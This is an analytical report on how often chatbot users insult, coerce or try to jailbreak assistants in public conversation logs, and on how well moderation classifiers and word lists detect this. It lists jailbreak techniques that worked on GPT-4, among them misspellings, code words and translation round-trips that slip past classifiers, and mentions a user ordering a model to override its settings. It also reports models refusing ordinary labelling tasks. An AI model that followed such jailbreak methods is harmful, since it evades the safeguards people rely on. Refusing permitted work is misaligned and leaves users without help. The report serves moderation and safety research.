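Markov and colleagues had seen a similar problem a year earlier at OpenAI. Their customers' messages were usually longer than the texts in public datasets, and models trained only on public data did poorly on those messages. They measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and runs from 0 to 1. For harassment it was 0.26 with public data alone and 0.45 after they added synthetic examples and labelled messages from their own traffic. Harassment was still one of their weakest categories, and they left it out of the service's first release.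 In a random sample of that traffic, annotators labelled 0.55% of texts as harassment, so the model had few real examples to learn from.

Giving the classifier the chatbot's reply along with the prompt made little difference. F1 rose from 72.1 to 72.6 and the share of jailbreaks flagged fell slightly, both within the normal variation between runs. The researchers had expected replies to help, since a refusal suggests that the request was bad.

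ToxicChat does not label the target of a toxic message, so none of these figures show whether a tool can recognise abuse of the assistant. A toxic label may mean that the user insulted Vicuna, asked it for something hateful, or wrote something offensive about a third party. The scheme by Zampieri and colleagues also has labels for whether an offensive text has a target and whether that target is an individual, a group or something else, but ToxicChat used only a yes-or-no label. A model could score 100% on this test and still be unable to distinguish requests for toxic content from expressions of hostility.

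ToxicChat's jailbreak label comes closer to measuring coercion, because many jailbreaks put coercive pressure on the chatbot. Judging by the jailbreak results, OpenAI Moderation and Perspective would each have missed about nine in ten or more of the coercive prompts in 2023. Neither tool has a category for coercion, and when they did flag a jailbreak, it may have been because of other content in it.

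### Newer moderation models

OpenAI replaced its older moderation models with omni-moderation in September 2024. In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the area under the precision-recall curve for harassment is 0.832, compared with 0.619 for the model that Markov and colleagues described. Both figures appear to come from the same public test set, but the definition of harassment changed in between, which may explain some of the gain. Threatening harassment has the lowest score of the 13 categories, 0.637. OpenAI's evaluation doesn't include ToxicChat.

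Abuse of the assistant falls under the new definition of harassment, but people using the moderation service can't limit that category to abuse of the assistant. None of the 13 categories covers chatbot users who order the assistant to drop its rules or falsely claim to be doctors. OpenAI now lets developers score a model's input and output separately, which keeps the chatbot's own words out of the user's total, though insults by other people that the user pastes in still count.

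Meta's Llama Guard models are language models that read a conversation and answer whether it is safe and, if not, which categories it violates. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* says the score is the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer, and that users can set a threshold on it. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, the newer Llama Guard 4 checks both prompts and replies. Both versions have 14 categories, including violent crimes, defamation, privacy, hate and sexual content. None is for harassment or insults. The only one with "abuse" in its name, Code Interpreter Abuse, is about misusing a tool that runs code.

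According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, developers can rewrite the category descriptions in Llama Guard's prompt. A researcher could therefore replace one with "the user insults or threatens the assistant". But Meta trained Llama Guard on examples of its original categories, so the model would have to apply the new one from the description alone. The researcher would need to check its labels against human labels before trusting its counts.

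gpt-oss-safeguard makes this kind of customisation its main purpose. OpenAI released two versions of it in October 2025, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. A developer writes a policy in plain language and gives it to the model together with the text to classify, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), that text can be a single message or a full chat. Older classifiers, including those behind OpenAI Moderation, never see a written policy and have to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples.

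A policy for directed hostility could state the rule that Zeng and colleagues applied to their word list, and treat coercion, deceptive framing and solicitation as separate categories. The model can read the whole chat, so it could use earlier turns to work out what "this is garbage" refers to.

How well it would do this is unknown, because the published tests measure other things. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes these results:

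| Model | F1 on ToxicChat | Accuracy on several policies at once |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3 | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9 | 43.6% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 81.3 | 52.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 81.0 | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 76.7 | 32.5% |

For ToxicChat, OpenAI used a short prompt adapted from its own policies. All the models scored far higher than OpenAI Moderation did in 2023 (20.6), and higher than the model trained on ToxicChat (72.1). General-purpose models of 2025 were evidently much better at finding toxic requests than the classifiers of 2023, which matters because several of the best-known log corpora still use labels from the older tools.

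The accuracy figures look low because a text counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy it was given. With ten independent policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would score about 48%. A researcher with a single policy on abuse of the assistant could expect better results, but a model given a long list of categories is likely to get some of the labels wrong.

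OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on large collections, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat it. For abuse of the assistant, ConvAbuse has human labels for fewer than 7,000 turns, all from older chatbots. OpenAI deals with the speed and expense by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only the texts they pick out to the larger model. This works only if the fast classifier has high recall. A researcher who used Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 for the first step would lose almost all the jailbreaks before they reached the larger model.

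### Adding the target to abuse detection

Perspective came closest to identifying the target of an attack with two experimental scores, one for attacks on the author of an article and one for attacks on a fellow commenter. *peRspective* lists both and notes that they were trained on comments labelled by *New York Times* moderators. A chatbot is a bit like a fellow commenter because it is the other party to the discussion. But each score is based on a single text, so whether a remark was about the chatbot or someone else would have to be inferred from the wording alone.

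Other researchers have tried giving the classifier information about the person who receives a message. Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters*, used 153,144 replies on Twitter, about 16% of them abusive, together with the tweets they answered. They trained four kinds of model on different combinations of information. This included the text of the reply, the text of the original tweet, word counts and sentiment scores, and details of the account that received the reply. The F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

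| Model | Reply text only | Text of reply and original tweet | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Support vector machine | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Adding only the original tweet's text to the reply helped none of the models and made three worse. The best combinations of information did beat the reply alone for every model, and the researchers conclude that context from the original tweet greatly improves detection. But the improvement came with the word counts and sentiment scores, many of which describe the reply itself. In the random forest, the reply's negative sentiment was the most important of the tweet-based features. Details of the target's account, such as the number of followers, gave F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.34 on their own, and adding them to the other information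 changed little.

A more serious problem is that the labels came from Perspective, which doesn't take the original tweet into account. The researchers checked some labels by hand and found reasonable agreement, but a reply that is abusive only in context, like the "yes" in ConvAbuse that confirmed an insult, would usually get a harmless label. The experiment therefore can't show whether context helps a model recognise such replies, and it may partly reward models for imitating Perspective.

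The study also treats the target as the person who receives the reply and labels only whether the reply is abusive. A reply that insults the original author and one that agrees with the author but insults a politician both count as abuse. The equivalent for chatbot logs would be a model that is told the user is talking to an assistant but still can't distinguish an insult to the assistant from a complaint about the user's boss.

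## The moderation labels released with LMSYS-Chat-1M

Every message in LMSYS-Chat-1M comes with a label from the 2023 version of OpenAI's moderation service. The published totals don't measure how users treat chatbots, because they cover the chatbots' replies as well as the users' messages, and most of the flagged conversations involve sexual content.

### Where the conversations came from

Zheng and colleagues ran the website that hosted the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a service for comparing models. Visitors could chat with one model, with two anonymous models picked at random, or with two models they chose, side by side. The site was free and required no registration, but visitors had to accept terms of use that allowed the researchers to publish their conversations. The million conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses, or just under five per address. Vicuna-13B, the site's default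 model, accounts for 49% of the conversations.

The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal information. They kept unsafe conversations so that others could study them, and didn't filter out repeated or low-quality ones. They say most of the site's users were hobbyists and researchers. Some of these users probably provoked a model just to see what it would do.

Placeholders such as "NAME_1" replace some names in the text. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) found them in 28.2% of the conversations. If a user insults "NAME_1", a reader may be unable to tell whether the target is a colleague or a chatbot the user has named.

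### What the flags count

Zheng and colleagues published the following counts of conversations with at least one flagged message from either side. The shares follow from the counts:

| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of flagged conversations | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 54,427 | 100% | 5.44% |
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62.4% | 3.40% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 38.9% | 2.12% |
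| Violence | 9,499 | 17.5% | 0.95% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 6.6% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 1.6% | 0.09% |

A conversation can fall into several categories.

The 2.12% figure counts conversations in which the classifier flagged harassing language from either the user or the chatbot, including language about third parties, so it doesn't measure how often users harassed the chatbot. For example, one user asked the chatbot to play a pirate who was allowed to insult them, and that conversation counts if the classifier flagged the pirate's reply. Zeng and colleagues looked only at what users wrote in English and found a harassment or hate flag on 1.10% of user turns. That rate is per turn, so it can't be compared directly with the 2.12%.

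The published totals don't separate users from chatbots, but the released data have a label for each message, so anyone can recount them.

Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, looked at how the toxic messages came about. They took 500 English conversations in which OpenAI Moderation had scored at least one message 0.25 or higher, and read each one up to its highest-scoring message. In most cases the user had demanded the toxic text or strongly provoked it. One of their categories, emotional reaction, is close to affective hostility. It covered users swearing at the chatbot, usually because it had refused a request or given a poor answer.

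They disagreed with the classifier in 8% of the conversations. In 4.6% they found nothing toxic, as when a programmer asked how to remove the "children" of an element on a web page. In the other 3.4% they thought the message was toxic only in some contexts. The classifier was therefore mostly right that these conversations contained toxic text, but most of that text was solicitation. Its scores could also be erratic. A question about an adult film actress got 0.36, while a request for a graphic sexual story about a 13-year-old got 0.

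Schneider and colleagues also report that sharp rises in toxicity from one message to the next come more often from users than from chatbots. This is partly because they set the score before the first message to zero, so any user who opens with a toxic request produces a sharp rise.

### Flagged user messages as jailbreak "attempts"

Zheng and colleagues also used the flags to count jailbreaks. They defined an attempt as a conversation in which the classifier flagged at least one user message, and a success as a conversation in which it flagged at least one of the model's replies. They published counts for seven of the 25 models, from which the attempt rates follow:

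| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Attempt rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% | 13,463 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% | 2,112 |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% | 6,721 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% | 53 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% | 109 |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% | 18 |

Under this definition, a conversation can count as an attempted jailbreak even if the user didn't try to get around any rules. Vicuna and Alpaca had no safety training, so a user who wanted an explicit story could just ask for one. The conversation counts as an attempted jailbreak if the classifier flagged the request, and as a successful one if it flagged the story. A user who only swore at GPT-4 over a bad answer could also count as having attempted a jailbreak.

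Erotica probably explains most of the figure for Vicuna-33B, whose attempt rate is seven times that of the smaller Vicuna model. The table also breaks down the jailbreak conversations by category, and 6,279 of those with Vicuna-33B were sexual, against 809 for harassment. These category counts seem to describe the models' replies, because the counts for Llama 2 add up to only 46, far fewer than its 831 attempts. If so, Vicuna-33B's flagged replies were mostly sexual, and users had presumably requested that content.

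Meanwhile, the definition misses many real jailbreaks. Zheng and colleagues list six techniques that worked on GPT-4:

- asking for a content warning at the start of the answer
- claiming an educational purpose
- asking the model to rewrite its answer in a more extreme form
- misspelling the telling words
- replacing those words with code words
- having the model translate the text into another language and back

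The last three can hide the words a classifier would react to. A conversation that relies on them counts as an attempt only if the classifier flags something else the user wrote. OpenAI Moderation also missed about nine in ten jailbreaks in *ToxicChat*.

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a user bluntly orders the model to override its content settings and then asks for a sentence containing a racial slur. OpenAI's 006 moderation model, the newer version at the time, didn't flag this. It also missed a plain request for help with an erotic story, so the attempt count leaves out some erotica too. A model's attempt rate could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate of jailbreaking, and the table doesn't give enough information to correct for this.

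One person could have a large effect on the rates for models with less traffic. GPT-4's 5.0% represents 368 conversations, so a single user with 100 of them would account for 1.4 percentage points. This may well have happened. Two of the three GPT-4 jailbreaks printed in the paper, along with the example about content settings, tell the model to begin with almost the same warning. One persistent user could have written them all, but the release doesn't include the user identifiers needed to check.

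The success counts have a similar problem, because each model received different requests. To compare them more fairly, Zheng and colleagues gave the same 50 jailbreak conversations to six models. The classifier flagged the replies in 16% of cases for Llama 2, 18% for Claude 2, 34% for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, 66% for Vicuna-13B and 74% for Alpaca. The models' replies therefore differed even when the prompts were the same, but these rates don't measure how often users attempt jailbreaks.

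### The test on 110 missed messages

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the classifier was missing a lot of harmful text. To test whether other models could do better, they picked 110 messages from the corpus that version 005 of OpenAI Moderation hadn't flagged, and labelled them by hand. They describe the messages as toxic, but also say that 25 are harmless. Each of the five categories has about 20 examples.

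The score was micro-F1, which pools the decisions in all the categories and computes a single F1 from them. The language models had to sort the messages using written definitions of the categories, either with no example or with one:

| Model | One example | No example |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned for moderation | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.35 |
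| Claude 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI Moderation, version 006 | – | 0.36 |

Llama 2 scored almost nothing because it refused nearly every labelling task, and Claude 2 refused some of them.

Every toxic message in the test is one that the previous version, 005, had missed, so version 005 would have a recall of zero however well it did on the rest of the corpus. Version 006 probably had some of the same weaknesses, so its score of 0.36 does not show that OpenAI Moderation missed most of the toxic messages in the corpus.

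Suppose a log contains 1,000 toxic messages and the old version flags 800 of them. The test draws only on the 200 it missed. If the new version flags the same 800 and 60 of those 200, its recall is 86% on the whole log but about 30% on the test.

The test also has about as many examples of self-harm as of sexual content, although the classifier flagged 39 times as many conversations for sexual content as for self-harm. The test shows that OpenAI Moderation missed harmful messages that GPT-4 could recognise, but estimating how many it missed would require a random sample of unflagged messages.

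The recall of 11.7% on *ToxicChat*, whose prompts were not chosen for being hard to classify, comes closer to such an estimate. Suh and Chang's results also suggest that the flags are incomplete. They had a 2026 language model label the topics of a sample of deduplicated English conversations from the corpus, and it marked 10.4% as adult or illicit content, compared with 4.6% in WildChat. The 10.4% is about three times the 3.4% of conversations that OpenAI Moderation flagged as sexual, though Suh and Chang's category is broader.

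Relabelling the corpus with omni-moderation, the current model in OpenAI's *Moderation*, would probably give different totals.

### Scripted and repeated prompts

Zheng and colleagues sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics and found many near-identical, templated prompts in two of them. They suspected that scripts had submitted these in batches. They left removing duplicates to later work, so the counts of flagged conversations include the repeats.

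Others have since tried to remove the scripted conversations, using different rules. Schneider and colleagues kept 295,000 of 777,000 English conversations, or 38%. They dropped conversations whose first message appeared more than three times or had the same first or last 25 characters as another first message. The second rule is probably too strict, because it would match two people who start with "Can you write a story about". Suh and Chang kept 415,087 of 766,545, or 54%, after removing exact duplicates, common templates and text that also appeared in other corpora. Their rules can also remove some genuine conversations, so the share of scripted ones remains uncertain.

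*FactBench* (2024), a test of how accurately models state facts, draws on the same corpus. It reports that some users had sent thousands of identical prompts. It also treats the corpus's language labels as unreliable and uses another model to identify the English conversations. Studies of hostility that rely on those labels when searching for English insults may include conversations in other languages or leave out English ones.

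A script that sends the same question or template 1,000 times lowers the flag rate if the text is harmless and raises it if the text is explicit. It isn't always clear whether a prompt is harmless. Schneider and colleagues found almost 1,000 copies of a message asking the chatbot to write a single dot and wait for the next prompt. Nothing in that message should trigger the classifier. But one of the GPT-4 jailbreaks that Zheng and colleagues print also begins with a request for a single dot, and the user's next message asks for an explicit story.

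## How much hostility in LMSYS-Chat-1M is aimed at the assistant

The moderation labels released with LMSYS-Chat-1M mark harassing language but not whom the user is attacking. In an audit published in September 2026, Zeng, Hasan and He tried to measure hostility toward the assistant in the corpus's 777,453 English conversations, which contain 1,498,473 user turns. They wrote a list of word patterns for such hostility, compared its flags with the moderation labels for the same turns, and checked samples of both. The list or the labels flagged 4.96% of user turns. After correcting for wrong flags, the researchers estimate that users mistreat the assistant in 0.90% of turns.

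That estimate uses a broad definition of mistreatment that includes some requests for sexual text, and it covers only messages that the list or the harassment labels picked up.

### The word list

The list has 92 patterns in eight categories. Each pattern is a search expression that matches many phrasings. For example, one insult pattern matches "you are" followed by any of nearly twenty words such as "useless" or "incompetent", with an optional "so" or "really" in between.

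| Category | What the patterns look for | Patterns | Share of user turns flagged | Turns flagged (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Swear words | 16 | 0.79% | 11,800 |
| Sexual coercion | Requests for explicit text, words for erotica | 10 | 0.45% | 6,700 |
| Demands | Curt orders such as "get to the point" | 11 | 0.45% | 6,700 |
| Jailbreak coercion | Orders to drop the rules or act as an unrestricted model | 16 | 0.43% | 6,400 |
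| Insults | Insults to the chatbot, and a few insulting words on their own | 15 | 0.086% | 1,300 |
| Threats | Threats to delete or harm the chatbot, "shut up", "I hate you" | 9 | 0.023% | 340 |
| Identity hate | Attacks on ethnic, religious and other groups | 7 | 0.010% | 150 |
| Deceptive manipulation | Claims of authority made to get an answer | 8 | 0.002% | 30 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded rates. The eight rates add up to 2.24%, although the list flagged only 2.12% of turns, because some turns match several categories. Profanity, sexual coercion, demands and jailbreak coercion account for about 95% of the matches, so insults and threats, which most people would think of as abuse, add very little to the list's total.

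The patterns are public, and some match more than their category names suggest. Most insult patterns require a phrase like "you are" or a word for the chatbot, but a few words, including "idiot" and "moron", match anywhere. "My boss is an idiot" would be flagged as an insult. The threat patterns include "shut up" and "I hate you", which are hostile but aren't threats. A polite question ending in "yes or no?" matches a pattern for demands.

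Three jailbreak patterns match phrases such as "developer mode" and "no restrictions" wherever they appear, so they would flag someone asking how to turn on developer mode on a phone. For 907 flags, about 14% of the jailbreak category, these patterns were the only match. Zeng and colleagues say they would tighten them before changing anything else.

People also paste in stories, articles and code that contain swear words, so in long turns the list counts a match only near the beginning or the end, presumably because users tend to put their own instructions there. Without this rule, the list would have flagged 1.03% of turns for profanity instead of 0.79%, and 0.114% for insults instead of 0.086%. The rule removes about a quarter of the matches for profanity, insults and threats. Some of those could be genuine, as when a user insults the chatbot in the middle of a long complaint. The rule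 doesn't apply to the jailbreak patterns, which can match anywhere in a message of any length.

### How often the list and the moderation labels agree

The audit compares the list with the labels that Zheng and colleagues released for each message. Zeng and colleagues used only the labels on user turns. They combined harassment, hate and the threatening versions of both into one harassment flag, which gives these counts:

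| | Harassment flag | No harassment flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the list | 3,240 | 28,515 | 31,755 (2.12%) |
| Not flagged by the list | 13,244 | 1,453,474 | 1,466,718 |
| Total | 16,484 (1.10%) | 1,481,989 | 1,498,473 |

Only about 10% of the turns that the list flagged also had a harassment flag, and the list flagged only about 20% of the turns that had a harassment flag. If the two detectors were unrelated, about 350 turns would have had both flags. The actual number was nine times as high, so the detectors are related, but only weakly.

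The list and the harassment labels agree on 97.2% of all turns, since neither flags most of them. Chance agreement is 96.8%, so Cohen's kappa is (0.972 − 0.968) ÷ (1 − 0.968), or 0.12 using unrounded figures. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the list flags nearly twice as many turns as the harassment labels do. Even if the list caught every turn with a harassment flag, kappa would be only 0.68.

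Zeng and colleagues attribute the low kappa to a difference in purpose, since the list is meant to detect attacks on the assistant and the moderation labels mark toxic text. This is partly true. The classifier has no category for orders to ignore the rules, and the list has few patterns for requests for racist stories. But one or both detectors making many mistakes could also produce a low kappa, and the checks on samples suggest that this is happening too.

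The 4.96% total includes turns with any moderation flag, such as those for sexual content, violence and self-harm. About 29,000 turns, or 2% of the total, had only such flags and matched neither the list nor the harassment labels. The 0.90% estimate excludes them.

### How many flags were genuine

Zeng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each flag in samples of flagged turns was genuine. They gave it only the text of each turn, without the rest of the conversation or any labelled examples.

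The judge gave verdicts on 551 of the list's flags and accepted 37.6% of them. This average isn't a good guide to the whole corpus because rare categories are overrepresented. The sample includes 76 flags for identity hate and 74 for jailbreak coercion, although jailbreak flags are about 43 times as common in the logs.

Precision was 82.4% for jailbreak coercion, 11.5% for profanity and 1.3% for identity hate. It was below 30% for demands and at least 30% for sexual coercion, insults, threats and deceptive manipulation.

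Precision for profanity was low mainly because genuine cases are rare. The patterns wrongly flagged only about 0.7% of harmless turns, but genuine cases made up about 0.09% of all turns, so nearly nine in ten flags were wrong.

The judge also checked turns that had a harassment flag but that the list had missed, and only 8.1% of these were aimed at the assistant. In one typical case, a user asked for a racist story. Schneider and colleagues, who read conversations from the same corpus, describe a message that the classifier scored as toxic because the user had pasted in a list of insults and asked the chatbot to rate their toxicity. Among turns that both the list and the harassment labels flagged, 35.0% were aimed at the assistant.

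The 8.1% comes from seven genuine cases in what must have been a sample of about 86 turns, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%. The sample behind the 35.0% doesn't include any turns from the end of the dataset, because Zeng and colleagues drew it from the first 2,000 of the 3,240 turns with both flags.

One of the researchers then relabelled some of the same turns without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researcher and the judge agreed on 50 of 55 profanity flags, all 22 turns with only a harassment flag, and 10 of 12 turns with both flags. This is reasonable agreement, though kappa for the profanity flags was only about 0.62. The researcher was usually more lenient, accepting nine of the 55 profanity flags while the judge accepted six.

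The 22 turns with a harassment flag happened to include five of the seven genuine cases in the sample, so the perfect agreement comes from an unusual group. More importantly, a person checked only the profanity category, and not the judge's verdicts on jailbreak coercion, which contributes more genuine flags than any other category. The judge may well be right about most of those, because an order to drop the rules is easier to recognise than an insult.

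The judge also couldn't always see the words that had triggered the flag, because the researchers had cut the sampled turns to 600 characters. In 13.2% of the labelled items, the matching text came after the cut. The judge would tend to reject these items, which makes the measured precision too low. Excluding them raises precision from 37.6% to 40.0% for the list and from 82.4% to 87.7% for jailbreak coercion.

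### The calculation behind 0.90%

The estimate divides the flagged turns into three groups that don't overlap and multiplies each by its measured precision:

| Flagged by | User turns | Precision | Estimated genuine turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both the list and the harassment labels | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| The harassment labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
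| Total | 44,999 | 29.9% | 13,470 |

Dividing 13,470 by 1,498,473 gives 0.90%. The flags covered 3.00% of turns, so seven in ten were wrong.

The small samples have a limited effect on the total. If the precision of the harassment labels alone were 4% instead of 8.1%, the total would be 0.86%, and if it were 16%, the total would be 0.97%. If twice as many of the turns with both flags were genuine, the total would rise to 0.98%. Leaving out items whose triggering text the judge couldn't see gives 0.94%. The list's precision has a much larger effect, because the 11,263 turns that only the list flagged make up 84% of the estimate.

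A bigger issue is that the judge applied different standards to different groups. For the list's flags, it checked whether the user, speaking in their own voice to the assistant, was doing what the category describes, so a direct request for an erotic story could count as sexual coercion. For turns with a harassment flag, it accepted only insults, threats or coercion aimed at the model itself, and was told to reject requests for toxic content. The total adds these groups together, even though the same kind of request could pass in one and fail in another.

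Most of the sexual coercion patterns match only a request, such as "write me a sexual story", and don't require any sign that the user is pressing the chatbot after a refusal. Such messages are solicitation, which can be entirely friendly. At least 30% of the 6,700 sexual coercion flags were genuine by the judge's standard, so the 0.90% estimate probably includes at least 2,000 of them. Removing them would lower the estimate to between about 0.45% and 0.77%, depending on the category's exact precision. These figures are rough because some of the same turns also contain orders to drop the rules and should still count.

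Of the roughly 12,400 genuine turns the list found, about 5,300 (43%) are jailbreak coercion. Jailbreak coercion and sexual requests together make up about half or more. Most of what the audit calls mistreatment is therefore an attempt to get something from the chatbot, and a smaller part is anger or contempt.

The 0.90% is a rate per user turn, and English conversations in the corpus average 1.93 user turns. If every turn containing mistreatment were in a separate conversation, 1.7% of conversations would contain at least one. If these turns cluster as flagged turns in general do, with about 1.4 per affected conversation, the figure would be about 1.2%.

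### What a filter on harassment flags would catch

By the audit's estimates, a developer who removed every user turn with a harassment flag before training a model on these logs would miss 84% of the turns that mistreat the assistant, including nearly all the orders to drop the rules. The filter would remove 16,484 turns, including about 2,207 of the estimated 13,470 that mistreat the assistant. About 14,300 of the removed turns, or 87%, would not have been aimed at the assistant.

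The same estimates allow a comparison with other filters:

| Remove every user turn with | Turns removed | Share of removed turns that are genuine | Share of the estimated mistreatment removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harassment flag | 16,484 | 13% | 16% |
| A flag from the list | 31,755 | 39% | 92% |
| Either | 44,999 | 30% | 100% |
| Both | 3,240 | 35% | 8% |

The 100% and 92% make the list look better than it is because the estimated total contains only turns that the list or the harassment labels flagged. The total leaves out mistreatment that both missed, so the harassment filter's true share is probably below 16%.

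Zeng and colleagues point out that requiring both flags raises the share of examples that abuse the assistant about fourfold, from 8.1% to 35.0%. That is useful for someone who has only harassment flags and wants a cleaner collection. But the list alone had a precision of about 39%, so adding the harassment labels doesn't improve on it, at least under the looser standard that the judge applied to the list.

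The harassment filter misses most of the mistreatment whether or not sexual requests are counted, but the share it catches changes. It would catch between a fifth and a third of the total without those requests, and about 13% to 22% with them, allowing for the uncertainty in the 8.1% figure.

A developer might also prefer to keep jailbreaks, since examples of a model refusing them can be valuable for safety training. For that developer, the share of insults and threats that the harassment flag catches would be more relevant, but the audit doesn't provide it. The classifier is meant to detect harassing language, so it should be better at catching insults than coercion.

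### Rough rates for insults, threats and deceptive framing

The 0.90% figure doesn't show how common each kind of hostility is. Multiplying each category's flag rate by its precision gives a rough answer. The following rates are arithmetic from the published figures, and Zeng and colleagues did not estimate them in this form. For categories where the only known limit on precision is 30%, the table shows the full range that this allows:

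| Category | Flag rate | Precision | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak coercion | 0.43% | 82.4% | 0.35% |
| Sexual coercion | 0.45% | 30% or more | 0.14–0.45% |
| Demands | 0.45% | Under 30% | Under 0.14% |
| Profanity | 0.79% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
| Insults | 0.086% | 30% or more | 0.03–0.09% |
| Threats | 0.023% | 30% or more | 0.007–0.023% |
| Deceptive manipulation | 0.002% | 30% or more | 0.0006–0.002% |
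| Identity hate | 0.010% | 1.3% | 0.0001% |

On these figures, the list matched about 390 to 1,290 genuine insults and about 100 to 340 genuine threats in almost 1.5 million user turns. Jailbreak coercion was at least four times as common as insults.

The insult rate understates how often users insult the chatbot, because many insults are counted as profanity instead. Schneider and colleagues describe a user who asked about a programming task and answered the chatbot's code with an obscene dismissal. The profanity list would flag that reply for its swear word, but the insult patterns would miss it. Insults, profanity and threats together make up about 0.12% to 0.20% of user turns. The genuine turns that only the harassment labels flagged add another 0.07%, if most of them are insults rather than coercion. The detectors therefore probably caught affective hostility in between one and three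 of every thousand user turns.

The combined figure is too high for two reasons. Some turns are counted more than once, because a user can swear, insult and threaten in the same message. A profanity flag also counts as genuine whenever the user swears at the assistant in their own voice, which could include swearing from delight.

Deceptive framing is the hardest kind to count. The list flagged about 30 turns for it, and 9 to 30 of them met the judge's standard. The judge couldn't check whether a user who claimed to be a doctor was one, so even these are only cases where the claim looks like a way to get an answer.

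The patterns are also narrow. One matches a claim to be a doctor, lawyer, police officer or similar only if a phrase such as "I need" or "please tell" follows within 200 characters. Another matches "for educational purposes" only if a request comes right after it, so "Explain how this works for educational purposes" doesn't match. An elaborate fictional scenario that makes a forbidden request look innocent doesn't match either, unless its wording also fits a jailbreak pattern. Zheng and colleagues listed claims of an educational purpose among the techniques that had worked on GPT-4, so such claims certainly occur in the corpus.

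The 0.002% is therefore best understood as the rate of a few stock phrases, and it doesn't show that users hardly ever lie to chatbots. A rate near zero from a detector with low recall gives almost no information about the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point in a study of automated judges that look for faults in AI agents handling transactions. On one set of conversations, a judge reported no faults, although human checks had found some.

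### Messages that both detectors missed

The figures so far are based on flagged turns, so they exclude mistreatment that both the list and the moderation labels missed. To look for such cases, Zeng and colleagues prepared a sample of 300 unflagged turns, and one of the researchers labelled the first 29. Four of those 29 (13.8%, 95% confidence interval 5.5% to 30.6%) contained mistreatment by the audit's standard.

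Taken at face value, this would mean nearly 200,000 such turns among the roughly 1.4 million unflagged ones (13.8%), compared with 13,470 in the main estimate. Even at 5.5%, there would be about 78,000, or more than 5% of all user turns.

This result is uncertain. All 29 turns came from a few blocks in the first part of the dataset, so they may include several messages from the same people or scripts. Of the four cases the patterns missed, three asked for harmful content or used role-play to apply pressure, and one pushed the chatbot into explicit role-play. None was an insult or a threat. The result mainly suggests that the patterns miss many ways of wording jailbreaks and sexual requests, where the line between coercion and solicitation is also least clear.

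The sample contained no insults or threats in 29 turns, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from zero to about 10%. People can be hostile without using any of the listed words, for example by sarcastically telling the chatbot that it has outdone itself, but the audit can't show how often this happens.

The true rate is the adjusted rate, 0.90%, divided by recall. If the two detectors together caught 80% of mistreatment, the true rate would be 1.1%. It would be 1.8% if they caught 50%, and 4.5% if they caught 20%, which is close to the recall of the judge in *Catching One in Five*. The 0.90% should therefore be treated as a low estimate of mistreatment as the audit defines it. It could be too high or too low for directed hostility alone, which excludes plain requests for sexual text, because the errors go in both directions.

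A better sample would answer much of this question. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling method Pinterest uses to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. A classifier gives every item a risk score, and riskier items are more likely to be chosen for labelling, though every item has some chance. The analysis then weights each labelled item by one divided by its probability of selection, so the large number of high-risk items in the sample doesn't inflate the final rate. Unlike the keyword sampling in ConvAbuse, this method lets anyone who knows the selection probabilities correct the distortion. LMSYS-Chat-1M already includes moderation scores that could serve as the risk scores, but they would be a poor guide to coercion, so a researcher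 would also have to label many low-scoring turns.

### Repeated prompts, other languages and missing context

About 37.4% of the flagged turns repeat the text of another flagged turn. For jailbreak coercion the share is 66%, so the 6,400 jailbreak flags may represent only about 2,200 different texts. Jailbreak prompts circulate online, so some repeats are separate attempts at coercion by different people pasting in the same text. Others may come from one person trying the same prompt on several models, or from a script. Without user identifiers, researchers can't tell these cases apart.

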